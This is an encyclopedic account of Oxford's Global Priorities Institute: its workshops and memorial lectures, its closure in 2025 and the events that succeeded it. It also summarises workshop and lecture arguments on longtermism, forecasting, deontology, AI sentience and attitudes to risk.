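# The Global Priorities Institute's workshops and memorial lectures at Oxford

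## The institute, its three series of events, and what happened to them after 2025

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford, open from 2018 until the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how people with limited resources can do the most good, counting a benefit the same no matter who receives it. GPI also ran three recurring events for academics from other universities: the Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research, the Parfit Memorial Lecture in philosophy and the Atkinson Memorial Lecture in economics. The lectures honour the moral philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson, who studied inequality. Both worked at Oxford and died in 2017.

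### The field and the institute's purpose

Global priorities research is academic work on how to use limited resources to do the most good. In the institute's research agenda, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues started from the fact that the world has more problems than anyone has the means to solve, so anyone who wants to improve it as much as possible has to decide which to take on. Much of the field is therefore cause prioritisation, which compares whole problem areas, such as global health and extinction risk, to decide which deserves resources first.

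Mosquito nets will very probably save some lives, while a project to prevent a catastrophe will probably achieve nothing but might save a great many. A donor choosing between them needs a view about how to act under uncertainty, and also has to decide whether to give now or wait. *Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research*, the Global Priorities Institute's general web page for the series, lists decision theory, epistemology, game theory and optimal timing among the workshops' topics.

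The main topic, though, was longtermism, the view that, because the future may be vast, our actions matter mainly for their effect on the very long run. GPI worded it in two ways. On its general page, GPI presented longtermism as a claim about which actions are best. In the calls for the *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (June 2021) and the *12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (June 2023), it presented longtermism as advice that those who aim to do the most good should concentrate on improving the very long-run future. Neither wording implies that people are morally obliged to do the most good, so someone who rejects that obligation can still accept longtermism. GPI treated the view as a thesis to examine and asked for arguments on both sides.

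GPI's reason for holding events came from its view of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of helping others. In an early research agenda, the Global Priorities Institute (2019) credited the movement with many new ideas and with boldness in acting on them, but thought that most academics had not taken the ideas up because there was too little rigorous foundational research. Its core belief was that an effectiveness-based approach to global priorities would not spread widely until there was a broad base of good research and more attention from universities. GPI was too small to supply these alone, so it used workshops and lectures to reach established philosophers and economists elsewhere who could start working on these questions.

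### Directors, staff and money

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves was the founding director. The Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page gives her term as 2017–2022, so she was in post before the institute's official founding date. The economist Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan was acting director in 2022–2023, followed by Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt wrote that GPI's economists had mostly done theory and that she wanted to add empirical work, for instance on forecasting and on how to get people to use evidence. She also planned to build a wider network of outside economists and expand into psychology, and was looking into whether the existing teams could contribute anything useful on AI. After Vivalt left, the philosopher Adam Bales became acting director.

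In the institute's last year, its team page listed no director, only a leadership team of two philosophers, Bales and Andreas Mogensen, whose title was Director for External Academic Engagement. Philosophers were also the largest group on the research staff, with seven philosophers, five economists (three of them predoctoral fellows) and two psychologists. GPI relied heavily on eleven affiliates for economics, including Charles Jones at Stanford, so most of its economists already held posts at other institutions when it closed.

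Much of GPI's money came from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, although it had other funders. Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 in February 2023 and later two more grants totalling £2,395,000, according to another of its notices. It classed all of these grants as work on global catastrophic risks. They went towards general operating costs, so the amounts don't show what the workshops or lectures cost to run.

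### How the workshops worked

GPI said it held two workshops a year, a larger one in June and a smaller one in December, but the dates match this only from 2023 onwards. Before then, GPI usually planned a third meeting in March.

| Year | Spring | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1st: 18–19 March | 2nd: 1–2 July | 3rd: 12–13 December |
| 2020 | 4th: 16–17 March (cancelled) | none | 5th: 7–9 December (online) |
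| 2021 | 6th: 17–19 March (online) | 7th: 23–25 June (online) | 8th: 6–8 December (online) |
| 2022 | 9th: 20–21 March | 10th: 27–28 June | 11th: 5–6 December |
| 2023 | none | 12th: 19–20 June | 13th: 4–5 December |
| 2024 | none | 14th: 13–14 June | 15th: 9–10 December |

Fourteen of the fifteen workshops took place, ten in person and four online. GPI cancelled the fourth as the Covid-19 pandemic reached Britain, and held each of the next four over three days instead of the usual two. GPI's records give different dates for two of the workshops. Its event list puts the ninth on 21–22 March 2022, which is probably right, since the conflicting dates include 20 March, a Sunday, and every other workshop fell on weekdays. The list also ends the fifth workshop a day earlier than GPI's other records do.

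Attendance was mainly by invitation. For some workshops, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also took applications, which closed about eight weeks ahead, and anyone who wanted to give a talk could submit a form explaining how the subject related to global priorities research. According to its published criteria, GPI looked for genuine interest in the field, a background suited to the workshop, an academic track record and seniority, and tried to balance disciplines (chiefly philosophy and economics) and include groups under-represented in them.

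GPI's preference for senior researchers was strongest at the smaller workshops. It said this was because the people already in the field were mostly junior. This makes sense given the institute's aims, since a professor who takes up a topic can supervise students in it and referee papers on it, which a graduate student mostly cannot do. The preference disadvantaged newcomers, but GPI still welcomed applications from students. In June 2022 and June 2023 it also held a separate four-day Open Student Workshop, each time on dates that overlapped with the main workshop.

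Selection by invitation also limits what readers can conclude from the programmes. A long list of well-known speakers is evidence that GPI could attract them for two days, but it doesn't show that they went on to work in the field. A shift in topics from one year to the next may reflect the organisers' interests as much as the speakers'.

The total number of workshops is slightly uncertain. The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI*, the statement that now stands on its website, counts 20 academic workshops without listing them. Besides the numbered series, the event list has five others:

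- a Workshop on the Economics of Catastrophe (June 2019)
- a Workshop on Longtermism and Non-Consequentialist Moral Philosophy (August 2022)
- Topics in Economic Theory & Global Prioritization (2023)
- the two student workshops

Fifteen plus five matches GPI's total of twenty only if GPI counted the workshop it cancelled. Without that workshop, the total is nineteen. The event list omits the fifteenth Oxford workshop, so another unlisted event could also explain the difference.

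### The two lectures

The lectures, unlike the workshops, were public events with a single speaker. In *The Parfit Memorial Lectures*, the University of Oxford says the philosophy series aims to encourage academic philosophers to research topics related to global priorities, and is organised in conjunction with the Atkinson lecture, its counterpart in economics. The lectures were easier to get into than the workshops. The 2025 Parfit lecture was free to anyone who booked, and the 2024 lecture was offered both in person and online, according to its listing, *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, on PhilEvents, an online calendar of philosophy events.

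Both lecture series began in 2019, skipped 2020 and then ran every year to 2025, always in May or June. The organisers sometimes scheduled lectures close to a workshop. In 2024, for example, the Parfit lecture was the day before the fourteenth workshop opened. There was no June workshop in 2025, but the Parfit lecture took place on 16 June and the Atkinson lecture on 18 June, about six weeks before the institute shut.

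### The closure

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. Its closing statement describes the institute's work, including its papers, its summer fellowships and a predoctoral programme whose alumni went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. According to the statement, interested researchers will continue many parts of this work. The statement does not include a reason for the closure.

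The Future of Humanity Institute, another Oxford institute with overlapping interests, had shut the year before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005. According to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. This does not explain GPI's closure, since GPI was a separate body and its statement mentions no such decision.

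### The workshops since the closure

No institute supported the Oxford workshops after July 2025, but two of GPI's former leaders announced another one. PhilEvents' *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* advertised a meeting on 23–24 June 2026 at Oxford's new Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, and the calendar entry lists Mogensen and Greaves as organisers. They kept the old numbering and again took applications for the spare places. The announcement listed 23 speakers, including five from Oxford, three from the London School of Economics (LSE), and others from as far away as Hong Kong and Western Australia. One came from Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. The announcement predates the event, so the actual speakers may have differed from those planned. It lists no funder.

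The description of the subject changed between 2021 and 2026. GPI's calls in 2021 and 2023 put longtermism first and linked the field to philosophy and economics. The Global Priorities Institute's *14th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, the call for June 2024, added psychology and referred readers to the research agenda for topics. For 2026, Mogensen and Greaves promised talks only on "philosophical questions". Their first example was transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, together with the ethical problems it may raise. Their second was how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds. The bearing of the long-term future on present decisions, previously the leading theme, came last.

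By the autumn of 2026 Mogensen had moved to LSE, and a second series was starting there. PhilEvents lists the *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* for 16–17 December 2026, with Mogensen as sole organiser. The call repeats most of the Oxford wording but replaces the clause about the long-term future with "foundational topics relevant to ethical prioritisation". That phrase is broad enough to include longtermism, so the change may be one of emphasis. Six of the eight speakers announced so far wrote or co-wrote work in GPI's list of publications: Greaves, Christian Tarsney, Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Harry Lloyd. The other two are Heather Browning and Anandi Hattiangadi.

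Unlike the sixteenth Oxford workshop, the London workshop has a research group in the same place. LSE has announced a Global Priorities Research Group for philosophical work on "ethical prioritisation", intended to help individuals and institutions decide how to allocate resources. Mogensen leads the group, which is part of the university's Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science. Its mission, which is close to GPI's, is to identify the world's most pressing problems, decide among them and address them, with an emphasis on impartial considerations of wellbeing. LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* advertises the group's first two posts, both four-year postdoctoral positions ideally starting in September 2027. The ability to do research on the large-scale risks and opportunities of transformative AI is "desirable but not essential". Both posts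 are funded for the full four years, though the advertisement does not give the source of the funding.

This undertaking is more philosophical than GPI was, and much smaller. It has no economics or psychology team, though candidates may hold a doctorate in a relevant discipline other than philosophy. The London workshop also restarts the numbering, which suggests a new series, but neither organiser has said whether it replaces the Oxford series or runs alongside it.

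### The Parfit and Atkinson lectures since the closure

The Parfit lecture passed to the university's Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics that grew out of the Oxford Uehiro Centre in 2024. It organised the June 2025 lecture jointly with GPI, and the university describes it as continuing the series. The lecture's stated aim is unchanged and still refers to global priorities research.

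It is less clear how often the lecture will now take place. The University of Oxford calls it annual, while the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) describes it as "held biannually", which strictly means twice a year. GPI never held it that often, so the intended meaning is presumably every two years, which would put the next lecture in 2027. The Uehiro Oxford Institute has not advertised one. Its events listing for November 2026 to January 2027 has no Parfit lecture, but that is weak evidence either way, since every lecture so far took place in May or June.

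The Atkinson lecture has no comparable arrangement. Oxford's page on the Parfit lectures presents the two series as a pair but mentions a new host only for the Parfit lectures, and no organisation has announced an Atkinson Memorial Lecture for 2026. The series appears to have ended with the lecture of 18 June 2025. This may be partly because of who was left in Oxford. Greaves and Mogensen are philosophers, the Uehiro Oxford Institute works on ethics, and GPI's senior economists were mostly affiliates at other universities.

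In 2026 Nuffield College, where Atkinson was Warden from 1994 to 2005, gave his name to a conference unconnected with GPI's lecture series. *The Atkinson Conference on Economic and Social Inequality* lists the dates as 10–11 September, with keynote lectures by Janet Gornick and the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion. The college organised the conference with Oxford's Department of Social Policy and Intervention and the Institute for New Economic Thinking, and invited papers on inequality in general, from wages and welfare states to social mobility.

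## What the workshop programmes show

GPI published complete programmes for five of its fourteen workshops: the three held in 2019, and those of December 2022 and June 2023. Nearly every talk in them has an abstract. The programmes for the three online workshops of 2021 cover two days out of three. The other workshops are poorly documented. The announcements of the *5th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2020) and the *9th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2022) contain no detailed schedule, though GPI promised one closer to the date. The announcement for June 2024 has no agenda either. GPI released recordings of a few later talks, including Loren Fryxell's *Infinite Ignorance* (2024), the only recording from the fifteenth workshop.

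The programmes are good evidence of which arguments people brought to Oxford, but they contain little evidence of how others responded, because speakers wrote their abstracts before the event and the programmes leave out the discussion after each talk. Some speakers were still working out their ideas when they wrote. The economist Julian Jamison warned his audience in June 2023 that he had no results yet, "just some ideas and questions".

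### The case for longtermism

Hilary Greaves opened the first workshop with the case for longtermism, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *GPI workshop on longtermism* (2019). Her rough statement of the thesis covers a wide range of decisions. In both private and public life, people usually assume that nobody can do much about the very long run and consider nearer consequences instead.

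In June 2023, Tomi Francis tried to make the argument from numbers precise. Francis's premise was that preventing a small probability of many future people suffering is better than preventing a small probability of one present person losing a trivial amount of wellbeing. This premise is so weak that someone who cares far less about future people than about present ones could still accept it. Francis argued that longtermism, as a claim about which outcomes are better, follows from it if there are enough future people whom we can affect with a small but not negligible probability.

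Arguments of this kind add up benefits across people, and not every theory of value does that. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, so a vast future population need not count for much. Christian Tarsney argued in December 2019 that this difference matters less than it seems. Suppose a background population of N individuals exists whatever we do, with average wellbeing b, and an action adds n people with wellbeing w. The average changes by n(w − b)/(N + n). When N is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − b)/N, so the gain is almost proportional to n. Average utilitarianism then ranks actions in nearly the same way as a critical-level theory, which adds up how far each life exceeds a fixed level, here b. Tarsney argued that the real background population is large enough for this to apply to us. Adding new lives then counts as an improvement only if they are better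 than the background average, which is a harder test than being worth living.

Many people also distrust reasoning in which a minuscule chance of an enormous payoff determines what to do. In the programme of the Global Priorities Institute's *8th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2021), Petra Kosonen argued that longtermism can stand even if we round very small probabilities down to zero. Tarsney had reached a result less favourable to longtermism in March 2019, using a model in which an action's effects become harder to predict the further ahead one looks. Longtermism did well in the model for anyone who maximises expected value (the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability) and doesn't mind relying on tiny probabilities. On some plausible empirical assumptions, though, the case for longtermism depended heavily on those probabilities.

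### Whether we live at the most decisive time

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, argued against Derek Parfit's claim that "we live during the hinge of history" at the institute's December 2019 workshop, according to the programme of the *3rd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2019). *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) opens with the passage in which Parfit made the claim.

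MacAskill disputed the hinge claim, that ours is the most influential time ever, rather than longtermism. In an earlier forum version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he treated the two as distinct views, since one can think that long-run effects matter most and still reject the hinge claim. A reader's outline of the argument, *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, defines influence as roughly the good that a person at a given time can do by spending resources directly rather than investing them. It also describes two common views that imply the hinge claim. One is that extinction risk is unusually high now and we can do an unusual amount about it. The other is that a coming technology, possibly AI, will let people alive today fix their values in place indefinitely.

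MacAskill held that, before looking at the evidence for the hinge claim, we should consider ourselves no more likely than anyone else to be the most influential people ever. If civilisation were to last a million centuries, for example, our century would start with a one-in-a-million chance of being the most influential.

By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after seeing some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Getting from one in a million to an even chance therefore takes evidence about a million times more likely to be seen at the hinge of history than at any other time. MacAskill judged that the evidence we have is not strong enough to overcome so low a starting probability.

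MacAskill (2022), the version published as a book chapter, also has an inductive argument. People's ability to influence events has increased over time, and we should expect the trend to continue, so later generations will probably have more influence than we do. A longtermist who accepts this has a reason to save resources for them.

The starting probability is the most disputable step. It is calculated as if we were a random draw from everyone who ever lives, when we already know that we live early and amid fast technological change. It is also tiny only if the future is long, which people who think we live in a time of perils doubt. Mogensen (2022) replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's definition of an influential time has important unresolved ambiguities, and criticised both arguments.

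### Accepting the values and doubting the conclusion

Dean Spears spoke later the same day, on joint work with Mark Budolfson. They granted longtermists all their moral premises and still concluded that we should focus largely on the next few hundred years. One reason is that, in practice, decisions to invest in the next 100 years come bundled with decisions to invest in the next 100,000. More important, in their view, is that other people will replace us and may continue, ignore or reverse whatever we start. So one of the best things we can do for the distant future is to improve the health and education of the children who will soon be making the decisions, which also helps those children.

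This argument is weaker for irreversible losses such as extinction, which no later generation can undo. But most of the extinction risks that longtermists worry about fall within a few hundred years, so Spears and Budolfson may disagree with longtermists less about catastrophes than about slower projects, such as designing institutions to last.

How often successors undo things is partly an empirical question. Zach Freitas-Groff studied close referendums in American states since 1900 and reported in June 2023 that laws which narrowly passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be in operation a century later than laws which narrowly failed. That is strong persistence, though a century is very short by longtermist standards and a law can outlast its usefulness. In a March 2019 talk on a similar subject, "Washing out", Jamison had pointed out that an action aimed at the far future makes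 a difference only if later events don't cancel its effects and the same thing would not have happened anyway. He thought these points weakened the argument for longtermism but did not defeat it.

David Thorstad's question in June 2021 was how many decisions longtermism covers. On the version he examined, the best choice in many decisions comes from a handful of options whose long-term effects are close to the best available. Thorstad accepted this for a present-day philanthropist who is free to give to any cause. He then raised two difficulties:

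- **Restricted areas.** The claim often fails once a donor has to choose within a particular cause area. A health charity deciding between two treatments may have no option with a large, foreseeable effect on the far future.
- **Unawareness.** The claim often fails once we allow for the fact that people don't know all their options. An excellent long-term option is of no use to someone who has never thought of it.

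On this view, longtermism holds for some important choices but not for many others. It still matters a good deal to a foundation with no fixed cause, which is roughly the audience GPI had in mind.

### Whether duty-based ethics must be longtermist

Deontologists hold that duties and rights limit what we may do to bring about good outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill have claimed that deontologists should be longtermists too. They argue that even a deontologist should be guided by outcomes when the stakes are high enough and other things are equal, and that the stakes in the far future are very high.

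Christopher Cowie and Arabella Lawler replied in December 2021 that high stakes are not enough, because it also matters how the benefits are spread. Most deontologists would refuse to let one person die to spare any number of people a mild headache. Cowie and Lawler argued that longtermist projects have this structure, so deontologists should not be longtermists. A malaria net gives a few people a large benefit, whereas an asteroid shield very slightly improves the prospects of each of a vast number of future people.

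The weak point is the word "prospects", because if an asteroid does come, the shield saves whole lives, which is nothing like curing headaches. In the programme of the Global Priorities Institute's *6th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (March 2021), Emma Curran argued that it is hard to prefer long-term projects without adding up benefits across people, including in the ways that critics of adding find most suspect. Curran argued that this holds whether we look at people's chances beforehand or at what happens to them in the end.

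Francis offered two replies in 2023. The first was that if we should save n future people from a harm rather than one present person, then we should save kn future people rather than k present ones. The second was that if we should take each of a series of actions, whatever we have done so far, then we should take a single action with the same total result. Both replies infer a conclusion about a large choice from claims about smaller ones, so an opponent can reject either those claims or the inference. GPI held a two-day meeting on the wider subject in August 2022, which PhilEvents advertised in *Nonconsequentialism and Longtermism* (2022).

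### Whether anyone can predict the far future

GPI devoted 13 December 2019 to the problem of predicting the very long term, which it defined as anything beyond 100 years. Tarsney introduced the ten talks with three reasons for pessimism and three for optimism.

Benjamin Tereick explained why the scoring rules that forecasting researchers usually rely on don't work well for events two centuries away. These rules give forecasters points according to how close their probabilities came to what happened, and researchers use the scores to judge forecasters, reward them and help them learn. David Manheim noted that people known as superforecasters are much better than others at short- and medium-term forecasts, but that it was unclear how far the skill extends.

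Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij proposed self-resolving prediction markets, which settle without waiting for the event. In an ordinary market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out when something happens. Citing recent experiments, he argued that self-resolving markets behave much like ordinary ones, and that both depend on a well-informed minority of traders. He conceded that anything much beyond a decade was speculation, though the meeting was about timescales of centuries.

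Other speakers doubted that we need long-range predictions at all. Steven Popper wanted analysts to look for short-term actions that fit our long-term aims across many plausible futures, instead of the best policy under one forecast. The day before, Daniel Heyen had presented a related model, in which short-run predictions can matter much more than long-run ones to decision-makers who adjust as conditions change, even when long-run uncertainty is large. These approaches help more with problems like climate adaptation, where people can correct course, than with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to do so.

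The most pessimistic talk on prediction came in June 2023, when Rachell Powell argued from the history of life that morally relevant forecasts on evolutionary timescales are not feasible. Powell nonetheless thought the same evidence supports one fundamental longtermist claim, that human extinction would be a moral disaster.

Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock brought a plan for a new kind of forecasting tournament to the workshop of December 2021. Existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's future, are a bad fit for normal tournaments. Feedback on accuracy is slow, and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock proposed to score forecasters in two ways:

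- **Accuracy**, on questions with answers that organisers can check.
- **Predicting other people's judgements**, on questions that nobody can check. The organisers would also measure how persuasive the forecasters' written reasons were.

Subject experts and superforecasters were to work on the questions together. The design gives people a reason to try hard on questions where they can't be rewarded for accuracy in the usual way. The risk is that predicting what colleagues will think is a different skill from predicting what will happen, and a whole group can be wrong. A good score on the checkable questions is some reassurance, but only if skill at forecasting a few years ahead is evidence of skill at forecasting a century ahead, which was the open question Manheim raised.

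Tereick returned to the topic in June 2022 with a talk on short-term proxies for long-term forecasts, listed in the Global Priorities Institute's *10th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2022). The programme of the institute's *13th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2023) lists a related talk by Drazen Prelec, "Truthfulness and truth when verification is lacking".

### How much of it concerned AI

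| Workshop | Talks on record | Mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 16 | 0 |
| July 2019 | 30 | 2 |
| December 2019 | 22 | 0 |
| March 2021 (two days of three) | 9 | 0 |
| June 2021 (two days of three) | 23 | 0 |
| December 2021 (two days of three) | 24 | 0 |
| June 2022 (one day) | 5 | 0 |
| December 2022 | 15 | 3 |
| June 2023 | 38 | 5 |
| December 2023 (one morning and recordings) | 5 | 0 |
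| June 2024 (recordings) | 3 | 0 |
| December 2024 (one recording) | 1 | 0 |

AI was the main subject of two of the 124 talks on record from 2019 to 2021, and of eight of the 53 at the workshops of December 2022 and June 2023. Both early talks were in July 2019 and are listed in the Global Priorities Institute's programme, *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2019). Olle Häggström questioned the leading theory of a superintelligent machine's goals, which separates its final goals from those it would adopt as means to them. Lewis Ho's title doesn't mention AI, but he modelled whether a policymaker should start AI safety research early, when there is more time, or late, when there is more expertise.

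The three talks in the Global Priorities Institute's *11th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2022) were all about AI but otherwise had little in common. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five days before, so the talks are very unlikely to have been a response to it.

Jonathan Birch asked whether we could test an AI system for sentience as we test animals. Researchers look for markers, such as behaviours they would expect from a creature with feelings. These behaviours are some evidence of sentience in an animal, because it has not learned them from descriptions of human feelings. But many AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, and can reproduce the behaviours most likely to persuade people that they are sentient. The behaviours are then little evidence of sentience, because a system could show them whether or not it feels anything. Birch called this the gaming problem.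 He thought the animal method would work best on simple artificial agents, such as emulations of animal brains.

Vincent Conitzer discussed what happens when AI systems deal directly with one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. AI systems that stubbornly pursue their own objectives could end up with the same result. Conitzer argued that designers can avoid this by making AI agents fundamentally unlike human players. For example, though this is not in his abstract, two programs that can read each other's code could each cooperate on condition that the other will, a guarantee that people cannot give. But with such agents, Conitzer said, many of our intuitions about games, decisions and even beliefs stop being reliable.

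Richard von Maydell presented an economic model in which AI improves with use. Firms have to pay a fixed cost to adopt it, which may stop less productive firms from doing so, so von Maydell also discussed policies against AI monopolies.

Conitzer returned in June 2023 with a broader research agenda, in one of five AI talks at that workshop. The others were Maximilian Kasy's on democratic control of AI, Wim Naudé's on economics and existential risk, and Robert Long's and Becca Franks's on whether AI systems might be sentient and how to treat them. The total rises to seven if it includes Jeff Sebo's talk on legal personhood and Bob Fischer's on comparing welfare, both of which covered AI alongside animals. Long, Franks, Sebo and Fischer all spoke in one symposium hosted by a New York University programme, so a single outside group accounts for much of the increase. The workshop also had a symposium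 of four talks on falling birth rates.

The count probably understates GPI's later interest in AI. The institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* says that navigating AI well could be among humanity's most important tasks in the coming decades. The institute's publication list has thirteen philosophy items under risks from AI, all from 2023 or later, which is when the full programmes stop. None of the nine sessions known from the last three workshops was on AI, but nine is too few to show a trend.

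### From talk to journal

Several of the talks became papers in leading journals, going by the Global Priorities Institute's own list of publications.

| Speaker and subject | Workshop | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen, short- and long-run prediction | March and December 2019 | *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, 2021 |
| Christian Tarsney, the epistemic challenge to longtermism | March 2019 | *Synthese*, 2023 |
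| Christian Tarsney, with Teruji Thomas, non-additive theories of value | December 2019 | *Ergo*, 2024 |
| Emma Curran, longtermism and aggregation | March 2021 | *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2025 |
| Maya Eden, the social discount rate | June 2021 | *Econometrica*, 2023 |
| Bård Harstad, conservation | June 2021 | *Journal of Political Economy*, 2023 |

The social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a cost-benefit analysis reduces the weight of future benefits and costs. Economists usually treat the choice of this rate separately from the question of how to share consumption between the old and the young today. Eden's paper showed that, under standard assumptions, choosing a rate also commits one to a view on that question. If the social rate is 4.5 percentage points below the market interest rate, it is worth taking a dollar from a 70-year-old to give a 20-year-old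 ten cents, because 4.5% compounded continuously over the 50 years between them shrinks a dollar to about ten and a half cents. Anyone who wants a very low discount rate for the sake of future generations has to accept such transfers or give up one of the assumptions.

Harstad studied governments that control a resource such as oil or a forest. Each government can exploit the resource or leave the choice to its successor. Conserving is worth less to a government that expects the next one to exploit the resource anyway, so a small change in incentives can have a multiplied effect. A lobby can take advantage of this by paying for exploitation and a donor can do so by paying for conservation, though the two cases are not symmetric.

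Of the other papers presented as talks, GPI lists Kosonen's on tiny probabilities as a working paper and Thorstad's on the scope of longtermism as forthcoming.

Publication after a talk doesn't show that the workshop caused or improved the paper. GPI chose speakers partly for their academic record, and such people publish in good journals anyway. Eden's abstract already contained the ten-cent result, so the main work was done before the talk. Millner and Heyen presented their model twice, nine months apart, with identical abstracts. The comments they received in March may have changed the paper, but they didn't change the abstract. Finding out would require comparing drafts from before and after the talks, or asking the authors.

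## The Parfit Memorial Lectures and their arguments

Derek Parfit got philosophers to notice that our choices affect which people will exist in the future, as well as how well their lives go. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) called the part of moral theory about future generations the most important, which makes his work an obvious starting point for lectures on global priorities.

Introducing the first lecture, Hilary Greaves said that Parfit had been sympathetic to effective altruism and would have been a natural collaborator for GPI (Global Priorities Institute, 2019, transcript). Six philosophers gave Parfit Memorial Lectures before the institute closed.

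| Date | Lecturer | Title | Paper or other record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2019 | Lara Buchak | Should effective altruism focus on global health or existential threats? | *Utilitas*, 2023 |
| 14 June 2021 | Orri Stefánsson | Should welfare equality be a global priority? | *Economics & Philosophy*, 2023 (with Jacob Nebel) |
| 16 June 2022 | Jeffrey Sanford Russell | Problems for intergenerational equity | Recording and handout |
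| 13 June 2023 | Katie Steele | Reasons and caution in moral deliberation | Recording |
| 12 June 2024 | Theron Pummer | Future suffering and the non-identity problem | GPI working paper, 2024 |
| 16 June 2025 | Jacob Nebel | The procreation asymmetry: some puzzles | Recording |

None of the titles or abstracts concerns AI.

Buchak and Pummer turned their lectures into papers, while Stefánsson based his on a paper that he and Nebel had sent to a journal a year earlier. In the resulting papers, Buchak thanks Greaves, Mogensen and others for their comments, and Pummer also thanks Mogensen. These acknowledgements are more direct evidence that GPI's philosophers helped to shape published work than anything in the workshop programmes.

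### Risk, and the choice between global health and catastrophe

Buchak asked how donors should choose between reliable health programmes and long-shot attempts to prevent a catastrophe. The standard advice is to choose whichever has the higher expected value. Buchak thinks this is only one of several rational ways to treat risk.

In Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), we rank an option's possible outcomes from worst to best. We count the worst in full, because we are certain to do at least that well. We then add each further improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on how likely we are to get at least that far:

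REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the value of the worst outcome, u₂ the value of the next worst, and p₂ the probability of getting at least u₂. The function r expresses a person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for much less, and the person is risk-averse. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) applies weights like these to a trip to the beach. The trip is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm and 6 in hot, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. It has an expected value of 4 but a risk-weighted value of 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

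In an illustration with figures that are not Buchak's, a health programme saves 10 lives with probability 0.9, and a project to guard against a catastrophe saves a million lives with probability 0.0001.

| Way of valuing the options | Health programme | Catastrophe project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 9 | 100 |
| Squared probabilities, counting only the lives the donation saves | 8.1 | 0.01 |
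| Squared probabilities, counting the catastrophe itself | 8.1 | about 200 |

In the second row the project no longer ranks first and looks worthless, because squaring its small chance of success gives one in a hundred million. But this calculation treats doing nothing as a safe option worth zero, and so leaves out the catastrophe. Suppose that a disaster that would kill a million people has a probability of 0.001, and that the project lowers it to 0.0009. The disaster is now the worst outcome, so we square the probability of avoiding it, which the project raises from 0.999 to 0.9991. The squares differ by about 0.0002, which makes the project worth about 200 lives. Without risk aversion it would be worth 100, so risk aversion doubles its value.

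The right calculation depends on what the donor wants. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that benevolence is most fundamentally a desire that the world be better, and that a desire to make a difference, on some common interpretations, leads to different choices. Someone who wants the world to go well must include the catastrophe in the calculation. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* draws a similar distinction between the two attitudes and uses Buchak's theory to model aversion to the worst outcomes.

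Buchak compared three kinds of programme:

- **Steady programmes**, such as handing out malaria nets, do some good in nearly all circumstances.
- **Existential insurance**, such as campaigning against nuclear weapons, makes something terrible less likely.
- **Existential lottery tickets**, such as trying to colonise Mars, make something wonderful more likely.

If insurance, the steady programme and the lottery ticket all have the same expected value, a risk-averse person prefers them in that order, because they give the most weight to improving the worst outcomes. Someone who likes risk ranks them in reverse. Neither puts the steady programme first, which is surprising because people often defend health charities as the safe choice.

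Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, is a better reason to choose the steady programme. We know roughly what malaria nets do, but a donation that we think lowers the risk of war by one percentage point might lower it by two points or not at all. An ambiguity-averse person gives extra weight to the pessimistic estimate, so insurance and lottery tickets both lose value. Someone who dislikes both risk and ambiguity may prefer either insurance or the steady programme, depending on which dislike is stronger. At the extreme, however, someone who cares only about the worst outcome may prefer a health programme to a campaign that only makes war less likely, because the health programme helps even if war breaks out.

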